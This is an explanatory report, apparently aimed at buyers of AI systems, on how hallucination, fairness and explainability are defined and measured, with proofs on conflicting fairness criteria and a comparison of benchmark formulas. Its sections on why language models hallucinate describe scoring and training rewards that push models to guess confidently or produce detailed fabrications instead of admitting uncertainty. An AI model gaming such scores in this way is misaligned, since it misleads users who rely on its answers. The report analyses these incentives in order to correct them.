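The data scientists responded by adding filters for year and ship type, so that case handlers could choose which past answers the model received. They also required a case handler to check every draft. According to the data architect, choosing the right filters takes many years of experience. Junior case handlers, who were the least able to check the drafts, were particularly enthusiastic about the assistant because it made up for their inexperience. This evidence comes from one company using a model that is now old, and a newer model might well distinguish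 passenger ships from container ships. Someone would still have to explain the industry's unwritten norms to both the model and anyone hired to grade its answers.

### What papers mean by "hallucination"

Researchers have broadened the meaning of "hallucination" as the technology has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to work on machine translation in 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. In summarisation it came to mean a failure of groundedness, and as models began answering questions without a source, it also came to cover failures of factuality. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines the term much more broadly, including nonsensical replies, failures to follow instructions, and "ethical violations" such as defamation.

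*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) summarises two audits from 2024. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage of "hallucination". Venkit and colleagues read 103 papers on language technology, surveyed 171 practitioners, and found a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how users experience it.

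Despite its name, the "hallucination scale" that Müller and colleagues developed measures how reliable users perceive a chatbot to be. Users rate the chatbot on ten statements. In a trial with 193 participants, the chatbots scored 0.34 for factual accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1, but only 0.18 for verifiable sources and 0.09 for presenting answers without deception. So users may be bothered by problems that a count of false claims would miss. Müller and colleagues say that the scale does not detect hallucinations, and they have not yet compared its scores with any measured error rate.

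The most detailed audit is recent. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classified all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They found four definitions:

| What counts as a hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
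| Output unfaithful to a given text | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

The choice between the definitions in the first two rows can determine whether the handbook assistant passes. Suppose 15 of its 1,000 answers are confidently wrong, and another 10 are wrong but begin with "I'm not sure, but". The contract's limit is 2%, so the assistant passes under the first definition, with a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and fails under the second, with a rate of 2.5%.

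Kim and colleagues argue for the first definition because a confident error is more dangerous than one marked "I'm not sure", which gives the reader a reason to check the answer. Before telling them about this argument, they also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper. Of these, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work did so. The sample is small, and it is easy to agree with a distinction in a survey. Still, the answers suggest that the usual practice is partly habit, since few respondents defended it. They don't settle which definition a contract should use, because a tester can respect the distinction by reporting two rates.

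In their audit, Kim and colleagues also judged that the model errors studied in 48 of the 91 papers take outside knowledge or retraining to fix, at least in part. For 41 of those 48, they found no test of whether rephrasing the question would remove the errors, though in some cases such a test did not apply. If rephrasing is enough, the model may already have had the knowledge.

### Sorting errors by asking again

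Kim and colleagues propose to check this with a re-elicitation test. The tester takes a question that the model failed to answer correctly and asks it again in other words, with other instructions, and with different settings for how randomly the model picks its words. None of the new versions may contain a hint. The question then gets one of three labels:

- It is a semantic illusion if at least one attempt produces the correct answer. The name comes from a trick question in psychology, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two" even though they know that it was Noah.
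- It is a case of expressed uncertainty if no attempt is correct and the model admits in at least one of them that it doesn't know or isn't sure.
- It is a confabulation if every attempt is confident and wrong. Doctors use this term for false memories that patients produce to fill gaps, without meaning to deceive.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. Kim and colleagues tried the test on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia questions and no source text. They used 30 paraphrases per question, but about ten produced nearly the same labels. Adding paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the model lacks the knowledge.

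The label "semantic illusion" is weak evidence that the model knows the answer. For the median question with this label, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the paraphrases, and Llama on 13%. With so many attempts, some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses.

Kim and colleagues then re-scored 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, and had the methods' original authors run the experiments. Seven methods look for signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers. The table gives their average results under two labelling schemes. In the second scheme, one instruction invited the model to say "I don't know". The methods received only the original questions.

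| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions, without the invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of questions, with the invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Errors missed, without the invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors missed, with the invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Detected errors corrected, without the invitation | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with the invitation | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

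These methods were best at detecting expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination. A detector can therefore get a good overall score by flagging answers that express uncertainty. Of the 14 methods, only those that used outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%.

The miss rates are less reliable than the difference in corrections. They varied between methods, with standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points, and the 50% miss rate is based on the 4% of questions still answered with confabulations after the invitation. The difference in corrections, 30% against 4%, is much larger than the variation between methods, and it appeared in both models.

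One might object that this difference follows from defining a confabulation as an error that rephrasing can't fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were not given the paraphrases and that the difference also holds for methods that don't use rephrasing. This answers only part of the objection. If a model fails a question on every attempt, the question is hard for that model, and any method that relies on the model's own knowledge will probably do poorly on it.

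The bigger problem for a buyer is that the labels describe questions, while a contract is about the answers users receive. If the model gives a user a confident false answer but admits uncertainty under one of the paraphrases, the rules label this as expressed uncertainty, not as a hallucination. That is how the share of confabulations could fall from 36% to 4% without any change in the answers to the original questions. The rules can also count an honest "I don't know" as a hallucination, because the formal definition treats it as a semantic illusion if the model then answers a paraphrase correctly. A tester would do better to grade each answer as it stands, then use re-elicitation to work out how to fix the errors.

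### One definition with an explicit reference

Liu and colleagues, who first published their proposal in December 2025, think that the competing definitions share a structure. Each one assumes a reference world, meaning whatever counts as true for the task, such as a source document, a database or the state of a web page. Each also assumes a view (the part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source wins when two disagree). An output $y$ to an input $x$ is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false:

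$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

Here $C(y)$ is the set of claims in the output, and $T_{W,P}$ marks each claim as true, false or unknown, given the reference world $W$ and the conflict policy $P$.

Their opening example is a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage is the reference world, but not if the real world is. The handbook assistant has the same problem with its 20 or 25 days of leave. The contract can solve it by stating a conflict policy, such as letting current law override the handbook.

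The definition also covers AI agents, which act as well as write. An agent that tries to click a "Submit" button that doesn't exist has hallucinated the button. If an agent reads the page correctly but chooses a bad action, Liu and colleagues call this a planning error.

Suppose the assistant says that employees get a free gym membership, but the handbook never mentions gyms. Summarisation researchers would call this a hallucination. It would also be one under the contract, which counts every claim that the handbook does not support. Under the unified definition, the claim is "unknown" and therefore not a hallucination, unless the reference world includes a rule that the handbook is complete. The buyer would have to write that rule into the contract.

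The proposal also doesn't settle the dispute about confidence. Kim and colleagues treat confidence as essential. Liu and colleagues require only a false claim, although they leave out vague hedges such as "probably", which no one can mark as true or false. They also want to exclude cases where a model is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. Their formula can't exclude these cases because it uses only the claims in the output, and the false claim is the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

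Liu and colleagues defend a single definition against researchers who think it unnecessary because summarisation, question answering and agents each need their own engineering solutions. They argue that a common structure helps to explain why a remedy works in one setting and fails in another. Retrieval, for instance, helps a lot when the reference world consists of documents and much less when it is the state of a running program. They also admit that no complete reference exists for open-ended questions, and suggest using a bounded one with a version number, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The proposal therefore works best as a checklist of choices for the buyer to make and write down.

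Other critics object to the word "hallucination". Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024, as Müller and colleagues report, that it suggests a model misperceives the world, when the model generates text without regard to truth. According to Kim and colleagues, about 40% of the respondents in Venkit and colleagues' survey preferred "fabrication", and other researchers prefer "confabulation".

A new word such as "confabulation" would not remove the ambiguity, however. Müller and colleagues describe semantic entropy, a method that detects "confabulations" by checking whether repeated answers differ in meaning, and note that methods of this kind can't detect when a model is consistently wrong. Consistent errors are a clear case of confabulation in Kim and colleagues' sense. Liu and colleagues think replacing "hallucination" is unrealistic now that everyone uses it, and they are probably right.

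### What people mean by "fair" and "biased"

In *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Freiberger and Buchmann (2024) interviewed 14 experts about what a fairness certificate should cover. Twelve worked in industry, and two were academics who had taken part in algorithm audits. Freiberger and Buchmann sorted the answers into six groups of criteria with 18 subgroups, ranging from the training data to how a company monitors a system after release.

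The experts had different ideas of fairness. Five described counterfactual fairness, meaning the output would be the same if the person belonged to a different group. Four described conditional statistical parity, meaning groups get favourable outcomes equally often after accounting for legitimate differences such as qualifications. Six talked about inclusiveness, and one mentioned all three. A system that screens job applications could pass a test that swaps applicants' names but fail a test of outcomes, for example because it penalises career breaks and so rejects more women.

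Nine of the 14 experts said that what is fair depends on the use, so it matters which definition a supplier has chosen. Yet Freiberger and Buchmann report only one expert asking developers to disclose it. The interviews were open-ended and time was short, so the others may not have thought of it.

Researchers have published tests for measuring stereotyping, but these often don't suit practitioners' needs. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners. A representational harm occurs when a system shows a social group in a less favourable light, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. The practitioners' difficulties came from the published tests, the practical conditions of their work, the nature of systems built on language models, and the nature of the harms.

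*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) lists criticisms that other researchers had made of such tests: their underlying concepts are often unclear, their results often don't help people decide what to do, and many are of little use for studying deployed systems. A supplier who runs one of these tests for a contract may get a precise score and still not know what to change.

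Some of this trouble goes back to the papers that introduced the metrics. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology. It found that their motivations were often vague and inconsistent, and often lacked any argument for why the bias was wrong. The metrics also matched the motivations poorly. For example, a paper might open with concern about job applicants and then measure which words a model associates with each other, without showing that these associations affect who gets a job.

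Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers state which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. This is much the same as giving the explicit definition that Wallach and colleagues found missing from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Blodgett and colleagues published their audit in 2020, but *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs* lists several criticisms from 2023 and 2024, so the problem seems to have outlasted the models they had in mind.

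### Writing and checking explainability requirements

A requirement for explanations can be badly worded, which is a problem even before anyone measures an explanation. *From Quality Properties to Practice* proposes a guideline for writing these requirements. The researchers collected properties of good requirements from the literature and from interviews with three developers, then asked 20 practitioners to rank them. The final guideline has ten properties, including unambiguity, completeness and verifiability. The practitioners also ranked correctness very highly, but the researchers left it out because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement matches what users need.

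The researchers built the guideline into a writing tool that uses GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and tested it with six practitioners. Each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, or 23.5%. Everyone worked by hand first, so practice may explain part of the saving. The statistical model's uncertainty range was also wide, from no saving to a saving of more than half.

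Eighteen developers then rated the results and found no significant difference in quality, but such a small group could easily miss a modest difference. The study compared writing with and without the tool, and the practitioners used the guideline in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the guideline works. The ratings were opinions about the text and don't show whether a tester could have checked the requirements. A tester probably couldn't have checked the requirement that developers considered hardest to implement. It required explanations that would make a mathematics app "easier to understand", without specifying which parts of the app needed explaining, when the explanations should appear or how anyone would check the result.

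Even a well-written requirement needs a metric for the explanations themselves. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed 361 papers on explainable AI and grouped their metrics under twelve properties of explanations. Some metrics need human participants, while others can run automatically. The review recommends using several metrics to cover as many of the properties as possible. That is good advice for researchers who want to understand a method, but a buyer also has to decide which properties matter for the intended use. Otherwise, the supplier can choose the ones on which its system does well.

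## What can be proved about fairness criteria and hallucination scores

Freiberger and Buchmann's interviewees had different ideas of fairness. A buyer may have to choose between them, because some common fairness criteria usually can't be met together, whichever model the supplier uses and however much data the tester collects. There are also proofs about hallucination, but they place fewer limits on what a buyer can demand.

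### Three fairness criteria

Suppose an employer uses a language model to read job applications and recommend people for interview. Some applicants are suitable and others aren't, and the share of a group's applicants who are suitable is its base rate. Three group fairness criteria are common:

- Demographic parity: the model recommends the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates (or "equalised odds"): the false positive rate, which is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the model recommends, is the same in each group. So is the false negative rate, the share of suitable applicants whom it misses.
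- Equal predictive value (or "predictive parity"): the share of recommended applicants who are suitable is the same in each group.

A public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, set equal error rates against equal predictive value. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both findings on the records of 6,150 defendants from one Florida county. She also showed that, given Northpointe's finding, some gap in the error rates was unavoidable.

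### Why the criteria conflict

The proof only requires counting. Take a group of $N$ applicants with base rate $p$. Of the $pN$ suitable applicants, the model finds all but the share FNR (the false negative rate), so it makes $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ correct recommendations. If PPV is the predictive value, each correct recommendation comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones on average. Dividing the number of wrong recommendations by the $(1-p)N$ unsuitable applicants gives the false positive rate:

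$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exception is a model that never recommends an unsuitable applicant. Here is the result for two groups of 1,000 applicants, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
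| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Suitable and recommended | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unsuitable and recommended | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants recommended | 50% | 20% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The model also fails demographic parity, since it recommends 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

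The employer can equalise the false positive rates, but then either the false negative rates or the predictive values will differ between the groups. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5% while keeping the predictive value at 80%, the model would have to miss 80% of group A's suitable applicants. If both groups have error rates of 20%, the predictive value for group B falls to 50%, because the model makes 160 correct and 160 wrong recommendations for that group. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculates that equalising false positive rates at the same predictive value would raise the false negative rate for black defendants to about 70%. She suggests that unequal predictive values may be better in some cases.

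The conflict is much milder when base rates are close. With base rates of 50% and 40%, a model whose error rates are all 20% has predictive values of 80% and 73% and recommends 50% and 44% of applicants. A contract that allowed gaps of up to ten percentage points could therefore include all three criteria.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Their first condition is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 should be suitable. The other two conditions are that suitable people have the same average score in both groups, and that unsuitable people also have the same average score in both groups. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts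 perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof is short. Calibration makes the total of a group's scores equal to its number of suitable people. If unsuitable people score $x$ on average and suitable people score $y$, then

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p$$

For base rates of 50% and 20%, this simplifies to $x+y=1$ and $4x+y=1$. The only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. One solution gives everyone the same score, which meets these fairness conditions but is useless for choosing between applicants.

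Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem, which says that a system can nearly meet the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human decision-makers too, because it doesn't depend on how the scores are produced. A system can still have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates if it isn't also required to have calibration or equal predictive value, so *Fair Representation* (2021) overstates the result when it summarises it as a conflict between any two notions of fairness.

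All these criteria except demographic parity require the tester to know who was really suitable. Chouldechova warns that the COMPAS records show only whom the police caught. US police forces solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so if they catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the measured error rates could be misleading. An employer has a similar problem, because it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

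### Can anyone guarantee that a general-purpose model is fair?

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue for the stronger claim that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the rigorous sense of such criteria, even if the buyer demands only one. They acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically, but parts of it rest on other researchers' proofs.

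*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no fixed rule for accepting or rejecting people satisfies demographic parity in every population, unless it accepts everyone or rejects everyone. Any other rule must accept some people in one group and reject some in the other. In a population made up of just those people, the rule accepts everyone from one group and no one from the other. A similar proof covers equal error rates, except for rules that are always right or always wrong.

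The proof is sound, but it uses a worst-case population. It rules out a guarantee for all populations but doesn't show how large the gaps would be among an employer's likely applicants. Lechner and colleagues note that a designer who knows the population in advance can achieve demographic parity. They doubt that designers often have this knowledge, since the mix of applicants to a university, for example, changes between programmes and from year to year. *Fair Representation* claims approximate guarantees on several criteria for unknown tasks. This may not contradict Lechner and colleagues, because a designer can know the population without knowing the task.

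The proof also assumes that the rule stays the same. A language model can follow different instructions for each use, so a developer could in principle adjust its decisions to each population. Anthis and colleagues think current methods can't do this across all the uses of a general-purpose model, but this is a practical claim that could become false as methods improve. They suggest that models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in a way that suits the context.

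Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair. They mainly use a criterion called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a task should have similar chances. Suppose a website has one advertising slot, and an employer bids half of the time to show a job advert to each of two equally qualified people. A grocery service bids 60% of the time for the first person, who buys more groceries, and 20% of the time for the second, and it wins whenever both advertisers bid. The first person then sees the job advert 20% of the time and the second 40%, although each advertiser was fair by the standard of its own task.

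Anthis and colleagues summarise this as "fairness does not compose". Fair parts don't guarantee a fair system, but it is still possible to build one. Dwork and Ilvento's simple method is to pick one advertiser at random and apply only its rule. If the website picks each advertiser half the time, both people see the job advert 25% of the time. A buyer should test the complete system, because tests of its separate models can't show whether it is fair.

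The other arguments are practical or conceptual:

- Developers can't keep a model unaware of gender or nationality, because such information runs all through ordinary text. Models can also guess an author's age, location and gender from Reddit profiles.
- An attribute that should not affect one task may be essential in another. A lender may want to ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex.
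- Some criteria stop making sense. A search engine can be fair to websites by giving each a reasonable share of visitors, but a chatbot that answers the question itself may send visitors to none of them.

These are good reasons to distrust a supplier who calls a general-purpose model "fair" without specifying a use, but weaker reasons to give up on requirements altogether. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues start from the same difficulty and ask which duties are feasible for the companies that provide such systems and for those that deploy them.

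### A system with one fixed task

The argument mostly doesn't apply to a system with one fixed task. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, show how to enforce a chosen criterion even on a closed model, whose workings customers can't see. In one of their tasks, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the groups are defined by race. The researchers ask the model how likely each answer is, and how likely the person is to belong to each racial group given that answer. They then use examples with known answers and known race to train a small program, which turns the model's probabilities into decisions that nearly meet the criterion.

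They tested the method on five datasets, with GPT-4o and three open models, and report good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. They consider it more dependable than instructing a model to treat groups equally, since the effect of such an instruction can vary with its wording.

The method needs labelled examples, and its results may not hold if later applicants differ much from the people in those examples. It also requires using the model to predict people's race, which some buyers may not want or be allowed to do. It can't remove the conflict between criteria, so the buyer still has to choose one.

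The handbook assistant also has a fixed task. Its buyer could require that its hallucination rates for native and non-native speakers differ by at most two percentage points. None of these proofs rules out that requirement, provided the tester samples questions from the employees who will use the assistant.

### Why language models produce false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by relating generating true statements to recognising them.

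Their result is about base models, meaning models that have learned from a large body of text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. They divide the plausible statements on a subject into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. They then imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learned from, and half are random errors. The model "classifies" a statement as valid if its probability of generating that statement is above a set level, $1/|E|$. If it misclassifies a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the test statements ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors among the statements it generates is at least

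$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model generates the statements it classifies as valid and how often those statements occur in its training text. Training usually keeps this gap small, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities. So if a base model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, at least about 20% of the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

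Misclassification is unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern and are missing from the training text. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), estimates how common such facts are from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues extend this result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Both results assume error-free training text, and the errors in real text would probably raise the rates.

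A product can satisfy the bound without ever hallucinating if its $\delta$ is large. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". Further training can also change a model's calibration. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards.

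Gumaan (2025) is more pessimistic in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*. He cites a proof that no computable model can reproduce every computable function, and concludes that developers probably can't eliminate hallucination for all possible inputs. But a contract covers only a particular population of questions, so a buyer can still demand a hallucination rate below 2%, or even zero, if it will accept enough abstentions.

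### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think hallucination persists after this training because of how most benchmarks score answers. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points more on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

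Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ with each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that has a probability $c$ of being right can then expect a score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, so a guess held with 30% confidence scores $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$ on average. (The paper's text gives the penalty for this target as 2, but that is a slip: a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67% confidence.) The average scores for three levels of confidence are:

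| Confidence | Plain scoring | $t=0.5$, penalty 1 | $t=0.75$, penalty 3 | $t=0.9$, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a cautious model answers 700 of 1,000 questions, gets 665 right and abstains on the rest. A second model gives the same 700 answers but guesses on the other 300 and gets 60 of them right. With one point per correct answer and no penalty, the guesser leads by 725 points to 665. With a target of 0.75, each wrong answer loses three points, so the cautious model scores 560 and the guesser scores −100.

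Some exams already penalise wrong answers and announce the penalty in advance. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to do the same, because if the penalty is hidden, developers must guess how cautious a model should be, and no imperfect model is best under every penalty. They also want established benchmarks to adopt announced penalties, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. Some specialised hallucination benchmarks already penalise wrong answers, but a model that abstains would still lose points on all the others.

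The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that benchmark scoring causes hallucination. Whether it does depends on how much developers train models to do well on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues support the causal claim with an argument about incentives and a review of benchmarks, not with an experiment that trains models under both scoring rules. Better scoring also can't help much if a model can't detect when it is likely to be wrong.

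*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about incentives and lists eight benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. All eight were on Kalai and colleagues' list, so they add little independent support. The paper also points to another possible cause of hallucination. If the training reward favours long, confident answers over accurate ones, the model will learn to produce detailed fabrications. The paper appeared two months after Kalai and colleagues proposed confidence targets, and it is unclear whether any major benchmark has adopted them since.

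A contract should not use such a score as its only hallucination requirement. With a target of 0.75, an assistant that gives 850 right answers and 150 wrong ones scores 400 points, the same as one that gives 400 right answers and abstains 600 times, even though their hallucination rates are 15% and zero. The score also gives every mistake the same penalty, however serious, a simplification that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The buyer should therefore keep the separate limits on hallucinations and abstentions, but could put the confidence target in the assistant's instructions.

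### Requirements that a supplier can meet together

The conflict between fairness criteria comes from demanding equality, so the employer could avoid it by setting limits that every group must meet instead. It might require a predictive value of at least 80%, a false negative rate of at most 20% and a false positive rate of at most 5%. In the example above, the model already meets these limits for group B. For group A it would have to reduce its wrong recommendations from 100 to 25, which would raise the predictive value to 94%. That may be difficult, but it doesn't require a perfect model. However, the limits still allow gaps between groups, such as a predictive value of 94% for group A and 80% for group B.

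If the employer wants equality, it has to decide what to equalise, and that decision can't be derived mathematically. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately recommend no criterion, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". One reasonable approach is to ask who suffers from each kind of error. A defendant whom COMPAS wrongly rates as high-risk may spend longer in prison, so there is a strong reason to care about false positives. In hiring, a false positive mostly wastes an interviewer's time, while a false negative deprives a suitable applicant of the chance of a job. An employer that cares most about applicants might therefore equalise false negative rates and accept unequal predictive values.

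The buyer of the handbook assistant has a similar choice to make about how sure the assistant must be before it answers. A confidence target of 0.75 treats one wrong answer as three times as bad as a right answer is good. That may be too lenient for questions about dismissal and too strict for questions about parking. The supplier can measure how many errors and abstentions each target produces, but the buyer has to decide how much harm a wrong answer would do to its employees.

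## How benchmarks compute a hallucination rate

To show a low hallucination rate, a supplier can quote its model's result on a public benchmark instead of waiting for the buyer's test. Each benchmark's developers have made their own choices about the details that a requirement of "below 2%" doesn't specify, and the choice of formula alone can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Short questions answered from memory

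In a closed-book benchmark, a model answers from memory, without documents or a search engine. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, one of the best known. Each question is short and has a single indisputable answer. A judge model grades each response against that answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Wei and colleagues deliberately favoured questions that GPT-4 got wrong when they built SimpleQA, so error rates on it are probably much higher than in ordinary use. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models in 2024, each answered fewer than 40% of the 4,326 questions correctly, according to *HalluLens* (2025). *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) applies the same design to Chinese and reports results for more than 40 models. SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 revision from Google, keeps 1,000 questions and corrects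 faulty reference answers.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a broader test that they built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It works like this:

1. An AI agent writes questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It rewrites or removes ambiguous questions, and the researchers use results from leading models to keep the set difficult.
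2. The tested model receives each question without context or tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.
3. A model judge marks the answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The judge should mark "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.
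4. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct}+\text{incorrect}+\text{not attempted}}$$

This formula leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, rather than the share of its answers that are wrong.

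Jackson and colleagues also report an overall score, the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This is the scoring Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a one-point penalty for each incorrect answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models in 2025, since only three scored above zero.

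### Three denominators

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 800 right and 180 wrong, and abstains on 20. Model B gets 300 right and 200 wrong, and abstains on 500. Benchmarks use at least three formulas for the hallucination rate:

| Formula | Model A | Model B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 18% | 20% | A |
| Wrong answers ÷ attempted questions | 18.4% | 40% | A |
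| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 90% | 28.6% | B |

Model A gives more right answers than model B and fewer wrong ones, yet its rate under the third formula is three times as high. With no partially correct answers, the third formula depends only on the ratio of wrong answers to abstentions, which is 9 to 1 for model A and 2 to 5 for model B. The second formula depends only on the ratio of wrong answers to right ones, and the first ignores both right answers and abstentions.

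All three formulas are in use. OpenAI's 2025 system card for its o3 model used the first. It reported an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, which leaves 8% for everything else. *HalluLens* uses the second for PreciseWikiQA, its own test of short questions, and leaves out the questions that a model refuses to answer. SimpleQA's "correct given attempted" score is one minus the same measure. AA-Omniscience uses the third.

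The ranking of real models can also change with the formula. In Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so about 22% of all its responses were wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and an index of 4.8, so about 31% were wrong. Haiku has the lower rate under the first formula and also under the third (26% against about 49%). But if we set aside partially correct answers, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 46% for Opus. Jackson and colleagues class Haiku as having lower knowledge and higher reliability, yet a user would have had more reason to doubt an answer from Haiku on this test than one from Opus.

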